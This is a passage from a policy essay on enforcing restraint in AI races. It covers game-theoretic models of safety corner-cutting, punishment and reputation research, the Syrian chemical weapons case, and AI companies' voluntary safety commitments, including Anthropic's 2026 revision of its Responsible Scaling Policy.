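In the stag hunt, whether restraint pays also depends on the government's confidence, p, that the other side is holding back. With c at 50 per cent, restraint is worth 30p − 50(1 − p) and racing is worth −40(1 − p), so restraint is better once p exceeds 25 per cent. With c at 40 per cent, p must exceed about 55 per cent. A government that is more worried about the technology can therefore accept weaker verification of its rival.

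*Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the outcomes in the same order for AI that matches people across most mental work: mutual restraint is best, then racing alone, then both racing, then restraint while the other races. Its conclusion applies if the leading nations come to understand the risks of a race. The argument depends mostly on this condition, which excludes governments that doubt the risks, and those are the governments that most need restraining.

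In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. If both play unsafe, each earns 2 a round, against 1 if both play safe. Without any risk of disaster, both would do better by racing. But unsafe play builds up a chance of losing everything at the end. Over the whole game, two players who always play safe can expect 59 each, while two who never do can expect 68 each if they escape disaster and nothing if they don't. Mutual safety is therefore better for both once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent, although unsafe play remains the tempting choice in every round.

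Governments may disagree about the danger. Suppose one puts c at 10 per cent and the other at 50. The sceptic races whatever the other does. Knowing this, the worried government races too, because its payoff is −40 if it races and −50 if it holds back, even though it thinks a catastrophe is as likely as not. Proof that the worried government would have held back does not restrain the sceptic, which would still race alone for a payoff of 80. A threat or better evidence of the danger might restrain it. The evidence would have to come from a source the sceptic trusts, since a government that is behind has a motive to exaggerate the risk to slow the leader down.

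The worried government might still hold back if its own entry would raise the risk substantially. In the example, entry stops being worthwhile once a second racer raises the risk from 50 to 59 per cent. Whether two projects are that much more dangerous than one depends on how far competition leads them to cut corners.

### Races with no promise to break

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and can gain speed by cutting corners on safety. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the level of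 enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The easiest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against that, it runs an extra risk ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance at:

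**s = μ/(en)**

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With μ = 2, the equilibrium safety levels in the model give the following probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

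Every team in this model knows that a disaster would hit it too, yet most of these races are still dangerous, so sharing the risk doesn't by itself make competitors careful. But the teams can't stay out of the race, have no agreement to keep, and choose only once. The model therefore describes what happens to the parties if a norm collapses and leaves open whether they could have sustained one.

Knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger when the race is close. If everyone knows every capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. At e = 1, a team that leads by 0.1 accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster to stay in front. Inspectors therefore have to be careful about what they disclose. Proof that a rival is obeying a limit can reassure the parties in a stag hunt, but details of its progress could lead them to race. This is another reason to prefer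 verification that shows the other side only whether a computation obeyed the rule.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead matters. If two states differ by 0.1 in performance, the leader wins about 62 per cent of the time at m = 5 and 99 per cent at m = 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning.

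The role of luck also affects how dangerous it is for states to know each other's capabilities. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when luck mattered less (m above about 6). Below that, a state gained little by cutting corners even against a close rival, and a state that learned it was far behind might decide not to cut them. Openness may therefore be safer early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more dangerous near the end.

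They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending then rose steeply. The project went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain much of the change even if the model were wrong.

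A state's position in the race also affects what it will agree to. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager expect governments to accept limits more readily while they don't know who would win, and to lose interest as one of them grows confident of winning. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

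The leader can also discourage a breach by making restraint more attractive. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself because each side loses something it values if the exchange stops. In the earlier calculation, if ongoing shared benefits raised R from 3 to 4, restraint would be worth 40 instead of 30, and a breach would need a 29 per cent chance of decisive victory, instead of 18, to be worthwhile. But the leader has to be willing to share those benefits, and Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for coming first are high, the pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the rivals.

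## Finding who will punish, and why they would

A threatened penalty restrains nobody unless some party is willing to carry it out, and doing so usually hurts the punisher too. A government that cuts trade with a violator loses that trade, while every government that values the norm shares the benefit. Suppose ten governments each value a norm at 3, and saving it by punishing a violator would mean losing 10 in trade. Together they would gain 30 and lose 10, but a government that acted alone would lose 10 to gain 3, so each waits for another to act. Obeying a norm while leaving others to punish violators is called second-order free-riding, and it can destroy a norm that every party wants to keep.

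### Axelrod's simulation

Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt his program and ran it for far longer. It has 20 players, each with two traits that start at random levels between 0 and 1. Boldness is a player's readiness to break the norm, and vengefulness is its readiness to punish others for doing so. A generation runs as follows:

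1. Each player gets four chances to break the norm. Each time, the program draws a random probability that any other given player would see the breach.
2. The player breaks the norm if its boldness is higher than that probability. It gains 3, and each of the other 19 players loses 1.
3. Each player who sees the breach punishes it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. Punishing costs the punisher 2 and the violator 9.
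4. Players who score well above the average leave two copies of themselves in the next generation, those well below leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations change some of the copies.

In Axelrod's model, a violator loses three times what it gained each time it is punished, so breaking the norm is a losing choice among vengeful players. But a vengeful player loses 2 points each time it punishes, and a player who leaves the job to others avoids that loss. Vengefulness therefore tends to die out, after which bold players, who are more willing to break the norm, do better. Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations had three quite different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations.

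Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which players also punished those who saw a breach and failed to punish it. Punishing again took 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the player punished, and a player's vengefulness set the chance of both kinds of punishment. The norm became established in all five runs, but the longer test did not confirm this result.

| Version of the metanorm game | What happened to the norm |
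|---|---|
| Axelrod's settings, after 100 generations | Almost always established |
| The same settings, up to a million generations | Usually collapsed |
| Mutations ten times rarer | Collapsed much sooner |
| Cost and penalty for failing to punish cut to a tenth | Collapsed quickly |
| Gain from a breach raised from 3 to 10 | Established in almost all runs |

The norm collapses in the long runs because it has been so successful. Once players are timid, they break the norm only when almost nobody is likely to see. A player who sees such a breach can ignore it, because others are unlikely to notice that either. Vengefulness fades because lenient players go unpunished, until bolder players can break the norm more often without being punished. A larger temptation to break the norm prevents this by producing enough visible breaches for lenient players to get caught. However, Galan and Izquierdo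 point out that this depends on assuming that players who punish violators also punish those who fail to punish them.

The original penalties were also extreme. In one round a player could gain 3 points from a breach, lose up to 171 for it, and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Medieval Iceland came close to a metanorm when it outlawed people who sheltered outlaws, but governments seldom punish one another for failing to impose sanctions. If the simulation includes a strong group and a weak one, the metanorm alone isn't enough to sustain the norm.

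The simulation is too sensitive to its settings to predict how long a norm will last, but the way the norm fails in it is plausible. Governments might go years without a reason to punish anyone for an illegal training run, then find that nobody is prepared to do it when one occurs. They could stay in the habit of punishing violations by penalising small breaches, such as a late notification.

### Punishment among strangers

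Axelrod's players belong to one fixed group. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that people who keep changing partners can also sustain cooperation, even if they know only their own experience. Players meet in random pairs and cannot identify one another. They cooperate until someone cheats them, and from then on they cheat everyone they meet. In a group of 20, the number of cheaters can double each round, so one breach could spread to everybody in five rounds. A patient player won't cheat first, because the collapse would eventually reach them too.

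*Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explains two weaknesses in this arrangement. One mistake can end all cooperation, and a player who has just been cheated may prefer to keep cooperating, since retaliation would speed up the collapse. In 1994, the economist Glenn Ellison proposed fixing this by giving each round some chance of an amnesty, after which everyone cooperates again. The amnesty makes punishment milder and its damage less lasting, so players are more willing to punish.

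Governments usually know whom they are dealing with, so Kandori's other main result fits their situation better. If each player carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically, patient players can sustain any outcome that benefits them all. Others then only have to check the label and refuse to deal with a violator.

### Students who pay to punish

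Laboratory experiments test whether people will punish at their own expense. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter recruited 240 students for *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002). In groups of four, each student received 20 money units a round to keep or invest in a common project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 to each of the four members. If all four invested everything, each earned 32, but a member who kept everything while the other three invested everything earned 44.

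In half of the rounds, students could then pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. Fehr and Gächter changed the groups every round so that no two students met twice, which meant a punisher could not gain from the other person's better behaviour later. Even so, 84 per cent punished at least once, mostly targeting people who had invested less than average. In the sixth round with punishment, 39 per cent invested everything they had, while 59 per cent invested nothing in the sixth round without it.

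The students who received these punishments couldn't retaliate. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis told players who had punished them and let them punish back. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperative players became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups that had no punishment.

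Punishment also takes time to make a group better off. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) found that it did so over 50 rounds but not over 10. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) repeated the experiment with 16 groups of participants around the world and found that in some places people punished generous contributors as well as free-riders. Punishment did little to increase cooperation in those places.

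In most of these experiments, each person decides alone whether to punish. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles (2010) modelled people who coordinate first. Group members signal, at a small loss to themselves, that they are willing to punish. They punish only if enough others have signalled, so they don't waste effort when willing punishers are few. Each punisher also loses less as more take part. In the model, willing punishers can spread from small numbers if members of a group are slightly more alike than chance would make them, and they end up coexisting with free-riders.

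### What carries over to states

The students punished for reasons that states may not share. Many were angry with the free-riders, and they spent only small sums that an experimenter had given them. A head of government may be angry too, but must answer to voters, exporters and allies for the cost. The students also knew exactly what each person had contributed, while governments must rely on intelligence that the accused will dispute.

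States also differ in power. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, any student could spend 1 unit to take 3 from any other, but a small state may have to spend far more than it takes from the United States or China. States can also nearly always retaliate, so Nikiforakis's experiment, which allowed retaliation, is the better guide. When the European Union and the United States imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine in 2014, Russia banned most food imports from them.

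But states have some advantages over anonymous students. They can negotiate in advance, sign pledges to act together and compensate whoever suffers most. Governments could therefore do what Boyd, Gintis and Bowles model, though the model doesn't show whether they would keep their pledges when the violator is powerful.

### Developers that punish each other

Several researchers have applied this reasoning to AI companies. The basic race comes from *To regulate or not* (2019). In the simplest version, two developers compete for a large prize, and each works either safely or unsafely. A safe developer advances one step a round, while an unsafe one advances *s* steps, for example 1.5. If an unsafe developer wins or ties, it loses everything with probability *p*. The model scores each developer by its average winnings per round, so finishing sooner is worth more. If we set the prize at 1 a round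 for a safe developer that wins alone, then with *p* at 50 per cent the results are roughly:

- Both are safe: 0.5 each
- Both are unsafe: 0.375 each
- Only one is unsafe: 0.75 for the unsafe developer and nothing for the safe one

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers do better by being safe together if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33 per cent here. But a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe prefers safety only if *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78 per cent here. Between those levels, unsafe development tends to spread as developers copy whoever is doing well, although they would all do better if they were all safe.

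A developer can't solve this by starting safely and then copying its rival, because one round at the slower speed is enough to lose the race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, therefore let safe developers slow down unsafe ones, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. The punisher slows down too. If both lose the same amount of speed, *a*, and *a* is less than *s*, punishers have the advantage over unsafe developers when:

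**p > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r), where r = (W − a)/(s − a)**

*W* is the number of steps to the prize, and *r* is the number of rounds that a race between the two takes. With *s* = 1.5 and *W* = 100, the threshold falls as punishment becomes stronger:

| Speed each side loses | Risk above which punishers have the advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| 0.75 | 67% |
| 1.125 | 56% |
| 1.5, so that neither can finish | 33% |

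Punishment can thus work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the target, because punishers still share the prize when they meet one another. But second-order free-riding returns once every developer acts safely, because those that never punish then do just as well as those that would. The number of non-punishers can drift upwards until unsafe developers can exploit them again.

In the model, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group when the risk is below 33 per cent. Punishment that has a strong effect and takes little from the punisher can then slow work that they would all have gained from. Rewards avoid this problem. A developer can speed up a safe partner by sharing knowledge or staff, but this improves safety only if the partner gains more speed than the giver loses. Punishment reduces unsafe work under a wider range of conditions. Han and colleagues therefore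 prefer rewards while the risk is unknown, and penalties once developers know that it is high.

That advice depends on who suffers the disaster. In the model, only the developer that took the risk loses its winnings. If a training run could harm everyone, developers as a group would want safety even if disaster were much less likely, and punishing too much would be the smaller worry.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the model, in which developers are punished only if they pledge to work safely and then break the pledge. This protects useful low-risk work and reduces unsafe work in the range where the dilemma arises. Refusing to pledge brings little advantage in that range, because developers that have pledged work safely only with others that have pledged, and race against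 the rest. When punishing hurts the punisher as much as the target, some developers pledge and cheat. Punishment by an outside institution gives similar results.

Racing against a government that refuses to limit dangerous training runs would produce more of those runs, though racing against anyone who won't pledge may be tolerable in an ordinary product market.

People also respond to a rival's racing by racing themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 172 pairs of participants could punish each other only by racing too. A participant's odds of choosing unsafe development nearly doubled if their rival had just chosen it, and falling behind also made unsafe choices more likely. The researchers found these patterns after their preregistered hypotheses failed, so other experiments need to confirm them. The results still support giving the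 parties a way to penalise a rival without joining the race.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

Syria was a hard test of states' willingness to punish, though the other conditions for enforcement were fairly favorable. The rule was clear, almost every state had accepted it, and the violator was weak. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed the sarin but had no mandate to say who had used it. US President Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line and threatened air strikes, but Britain's House of Commons voted against taking part.

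Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which were gone by June 2014. This was the largest success of the effort, and it followed a threat of force that nobody carried out.

The attacks continued. The Syrian government had kept some sarin, and its helicopters dropped chlorine, an industrial chemical that no treaty could remove from the country. In *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, counted 336 credible chemical attacks. It blamed the government for about 98 per cent of them, and about nine in ten of the attacks came after the 2013 threat.

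| Response | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A joint team of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), 2015-17 | It blamed the government for four attacks and Islamic State for two. Russian vetoes then ended its work |
| UN sanctions | Western members of the Security Council, February 2017 | Russia and China vetoed them |
| Force | The United States in April 2017, joined by Britain and France in April 2018 | Missiles hit an airbase, and a year later three sites linked to chemical weapons |
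| National sanctions | The United States and the European Union | Asset freezes and travel bans on officials and scientists |
| New attribution | OPCW members, by 82 votes to 24 in June 2018 | A new team blamed Syria's air force for further attacks |
| Exclusion | OPCW members, by 87 votes to 15 in April 2021 | Syria lost its vote and its right to hold office in the organisation |

The OPCW could act where the Security Council could not, because no OPCW member has a veto. A two-thirds majority of those voting was enough both to name the violator and to suspend its rights. But voting demanded little of governments. Of the more than 190 member states, only three used force.

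American missiles hit Syria's Shayrat airbase in April 2017, after a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Syrian aircraft were using the base again within about a day, and chemical attacks continued. A year later, a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, and a larger strike followed. Reports of chemical attacks then became rare, and the last one for which the United States blamed the government was in May 2019. The strikes may have helped, but by then the government had also recaptured most of the areas where it had used the weapons. The OPCW did not suspend Syria's rights until 2021, so the suspension cannot explain the decline.

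Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and he fled to Russia. The new government invited inspectors in, and the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might need checking, far more than Assad had declared. The main work in 2026 is to find and destroy what he hid. The OPCW's members had made a full declaration a condition for restoring Syria's rights, which gave the new government a reason to cooperate. Assad has yet to stand trial. In July 2025, France's highest court cancelled an arrest warrant for him because he was head of state when judges issued it, but the court left them free to issue another.

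Russia's veto shielded Syria from UN penalties for years. If the violator were itself a permanent member of the Security Council, using force against it would also be far more dangerous.

### Who should pay, and when

Automatic penalties make it harder for governments to wait for one another to act, but somebody still has to declare the breach, and legislators can change their minds when they see the cost to their own country. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, an American law required sanctions on both. Within about two months, Congress exempted food export credits to protect American wheat farmers, and it later let the president waive most of the remaining sanctions.

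The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a better design. If one party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. A great power would have to agree in advance that such a procedure could be used against it, and could still ignore the outcome.

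Discretion over punishment is safer when breaches may be accidents. A compromise is a fixed scale of penalties that rise with each repeated breach, with old breaches gradually ceasing to count. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) includes a worked example. Such a scale would suit a stray drone or a late notification, but it would be dangerous for a training run that might give the violator a decisive advantage, because there may be no second breach to punish.

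The parties also have to decide whether a member may punish on its own authority or needs approval first, as in the World Trade Organization. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) models institutions that can penalise punishers, because officials may regard private punishment as vigilantism. Requiring approval prevents abuse, but it adds days or weeks to a response that may already be too slow.

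Punishing can become worthwhile if the ten governments, each of which values the norm at 3, share the cost of 10. Four of them could bear 2.5 each. If each promises to act only when the other three do, a government that withdraws saves 2.5 but loses 3, so all four have a reason to stay. The other six benefit without contributing, so each of the four would rather be among them. If all ten contributed, each would bear only 1. But any one government could block a plan that requires all ten. If the plan requires only four, any one of the ten could withdraw and still benefit. Real costs also fall unevenly, so the group may need a fund to compensate the members that lose the most trade.

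A small group can also agree faster, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky note in *Sustaining Cooperation* that exclusion is a powerful threat in small groups whose members can see accurately what each of them does. But a violator can turn to outsiders, and a verdict from a handful of rivals persuades fewer people than a vote of 87 states. Governments can therefore let a broad membership decide whether a breach occurred while a smaller group commits in advance to paying for the response. For autonomous weapons, the group paying would still have to be fairly large, because dozens of countries can build armed drones. For large training runs, it could be very small if it included the countries that make the chips.

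## Judging what a broken promise costs in reputation

Reputation may penalize a broken promise without requiring any government to volunteer as punisher. A government that has seen another break its word will demand stricter terms next time to protect itself, so it has no reason to leave the job to others. In *How International Law Works* (2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman used this idea to explain why selfish states might keep promises that nobody can enforce. The other parties may respond to a violation by ceasing to comply, retaliating, or trusting the violator less in future. Guzman gave most weight to the loss of trust. His essay *Reputation and International Law* defends this view against the lawyers Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who had dismissed reputation.

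States can't observe directly how reliable another state is, so they judge by its record. Suppose partners see an 80 per cent chance that a state is reliable, meaning that it breaks 5 per cent of its promises, and a 20 per cent chance that it is unreliable and breaks half of them. Then they see it break one. With these illustrative figures, the sum is:

- Chance of a breach by a reliable state: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04
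- Chance of a breach by an unreliable state: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10
- Chance that the state is reliable, given the breach: 0.04 ÷ 0.14 = 29 per cent

The partners used to expect the state to keep 86 per cent of its promises and now expect 63 per cent. If a promise certain to be kept would win concessions worth 10, the state's promises used to win 8.6 and now win 6.3. With one new deal a year, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reputation that never recovers, the state loses about 21 in total. In the earlier weapons example, a government that breached alone gained only 2 in the first year, so a loss of 21 would easily deter it.

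That loss shrinks quickly under less favourable assumptions. If the chance of discovery is only one in two, the expected loss is about 10. If the breach also affects only one in five of the state's later deals, the loss falls to about 2, which barely cancels the gain. A state that partners already distrust has less to lose. If they had put its chance of being reliable at 20 per cent instead of 80, it would lose about 0.8 per deal from a breach instead of 2.3. And if a reliable state would have broken the promise in the same circumstances, partners learn nothing from the breach. Reputation therefore deters a breach only if others are likely to learn of it, will treat it as a sign of future conduct, and have something the violator will want later.

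### Why states may lose less than this

In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) argue that reputation has weaker and more complicated effects than the standard view suggests. A state can have different reputations in different policy areas. After a breach, other states mostly revise their expectations about agreements that the violator values no more than the one it broke and would find hard to keep for similar reasons. A government that cheats on fishing quotas may still be a dependable military ally.

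A reputation for breaking agreements on one subject can still matter if the violator wants another agreement on that subject. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, other countries went on making trade and defence agreements with it. But when the parties tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave it, and President Joe Biden couldn't give one. A state that broke a limit on training runs could expect similar trouble in later talks on AI, but probably much less in trade talks.

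The legal scholar Rachel Brewster finds gaps in Guzman's account of how a state's reputation would keep it compliant. One gap is that decisions are made by governments, which change. Foreigners may blame a breach on a particular leader and give the next one a fresh start. A leader near the end of a term also has little reason to care what terms a successor will get. In the example, a leader with three years left would count less than 6 of the total loss of 21.

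Leaders also have their own reputations, however, which can hurt them while they are in office. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a leader's choices at home can influence foreign expectations, perhaps as much as past foreign policy does. On this view, a broken promise should worry Xi, who faces no term limit, more than a second-term American president.

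An accused government will also try to influence what others conclude. Morse and Pratt (2019) describe two stages, using accusations of torture against Sweden and Israel as examples. The government first denies the breach or calls it an accident, then tries to persuade others that the breach was minor or promises again to follow the rule. A state whose drone killed people without an operator's approval could plausibly blame a software fault. It would be harder to explain 145,000 chips running for 100 days as an accident, though the owner could say the chips were serving customers.

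A court or panel can make such excuses harder to sustain. Brewster (2013) cites the common view that legal review makes a breach more damaging to a state's reputation because it tests allegations and defences against accepted standards. She warns, though, that formal penalties can do the opposite. If a treaty sets a penalty for a breach, a state that pays it may appear to have bought an exemption instead of breaking its word. A fixed scale of fines for illegal training runs would carry this risk, especially if a rich government could easily afford them.

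The effect of shaming, meaning public criticism intended to make a violator change its conduct, depends heavily on who does it. The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that criticism from a rival can make a government more defiant, because its citizens see an attack on their country and reward leaders who resist. Criticism from a friend is more persuasive, but friends have more to lose by offering it and so often stay quiet. This weakens any norm that relies on the United States and China to shame each other. An accusation against the United States would carry more weight if it came from Britain or Japan, and one against China if it came from a country on good terms with Beijing.

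### Scoring companies' promises

AI companies make many of their promises in public, so outsiders can compare them with what the companies later disclose. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

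*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies' disclosures using a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average score was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. It may protect its weights well but say little about how, since details could help a thief. But outsiders then can't tell whether it kept the promise, so its reputation doesn't depend on whether it did. The study attributes the problem to vague wording and the lack of any system for monitoring the commitments or informing the public. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent.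 This may be because closely watched companies take more care, or only because large companies can publish more documents.

The next promises, made by 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published such a framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI.

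In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies generally did not say what level of capability would make them pause development. The criteria asked for more than the companies had promised in Seoul, so the low scores reflect gaps in the frameworks more than broken promises.

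In March 2025, Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public before publishing a safety report on it. It published a short report some weeks later and a fuller one after that. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The letter could embarrass Google, but it carried no penalty.

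### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is a harder test of reputation because the company had built much of its good name on safety. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original 2023 policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February.

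| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main promise** | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks acceptable | A set of company plans regardless of rivals, and recommendations for the whole industry |
| **When it must pause or delay** | When a model in training needs stricter security that is not yet in place | When it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but no strong case that the risk is contained, or when all relevant rivals have strong safeguards and its own fall short |
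| **Exception** | A footnote allowed weaker safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent ones | The duty to delay as leader ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| **Security against theft by states** | Required at the highest threshold for automated AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| **Public reporting** | Summaries of safety reports when it deployed a model | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

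The old pledge was less absolute than many people thought, because its footnote already made Anthropic's restraint depend on its rivals. To use that exception, though, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The new policy kept the safeguards already in place. The largest loss was the general promise to stop if future risks became unacceptable, whatever anyone else did.

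Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for action by others. Governments had moved slowly. One company probably could not achieve some of the security it might need later on its own. The policy adds that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

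Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made another argument. As Williams and Freund summarise it, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Any promise that the promiser judges for itself has this weakness. Outside review could also fix it, but the new policy requires such review only under narrow conditions.

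Critics mostly objected to how the company had used the old pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get that impression, but points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

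Mowshowitz and Habryka think Anthropic's reputation should suffer for breaking its promise, though they don't think it should have kept an unworkable promise merely because it had made it. Mowshowitz also fears that the change will make other companies and governments less willing to restrain themselves. Williams and Freund also worry that others will use it as an excuse, but they came to see the change more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

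People disagree about whether Anthropic breached its promise. It changed the text openly and said that the situation it feared, having to pause while others went ahead, had not yet arisen. A state can likewise leave a treaty lawfully by giving notice, as several European states did with the landmine treaty. But partners still learn something from a lawful exit about whether a promise will survive pressure.

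### Who made Anthropic pay

The clearest penalty was that Anthropic lost trust among people who follow AI safety closely. This may make recruitment harder or make those people less willing to defend the company, but nobody has measured either effect. Some observers already had little trust in Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he had never believed in the policy. The change surprised such people less than it surprised Anthropic's supporters, much as the distrusted state in the earlier example loses less reputation from a breach.

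No large customer or investor is publicly known to have left because of the change. The accounting firm KPMG has agreed to give Claude to all of its more than 276,000 employees, which suggests that big clients were not put off. This is unsurprising, since business customers want a capable and dependable product, and they get the next model sooner if the company does not pause.

There was no visible wave of resignations either. At least one Anthropic researcher, Sam Bowman, publicly defended the change. He said the company had misjudged how favourable the political climate would be and was looking for more effective promises.

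Governments did not punish the change. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law can punish a company for ignoring its current promise but not for replacing it with a weaker one. Around the time of the change, the US government put heavy pressure on Anthropic for keeping a different promise by refusing to lift its limits on military use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

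Criticism may have led Anthropic to clarify its policy. In April, Anthropic (2026) said that readers had found parts of the new text unclear, and added that it remained free to pause when the policy did not require it. It described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. That is weaker than a duty to pause, and outsiders can't easily show that a company failed to consider pausing.

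This suggests that Anthropic's reputation suffered little, and mostly among people with little power over its business. But this is only one case, and the company limited the damage by announcing the change early and promising more reports. A secret breach that caused an accident might do far more harm. Companies also have reasons to stop training that don't depend on an old pledge. For example, several paused some training after security incidents later in 2026.

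### A test for the next promise

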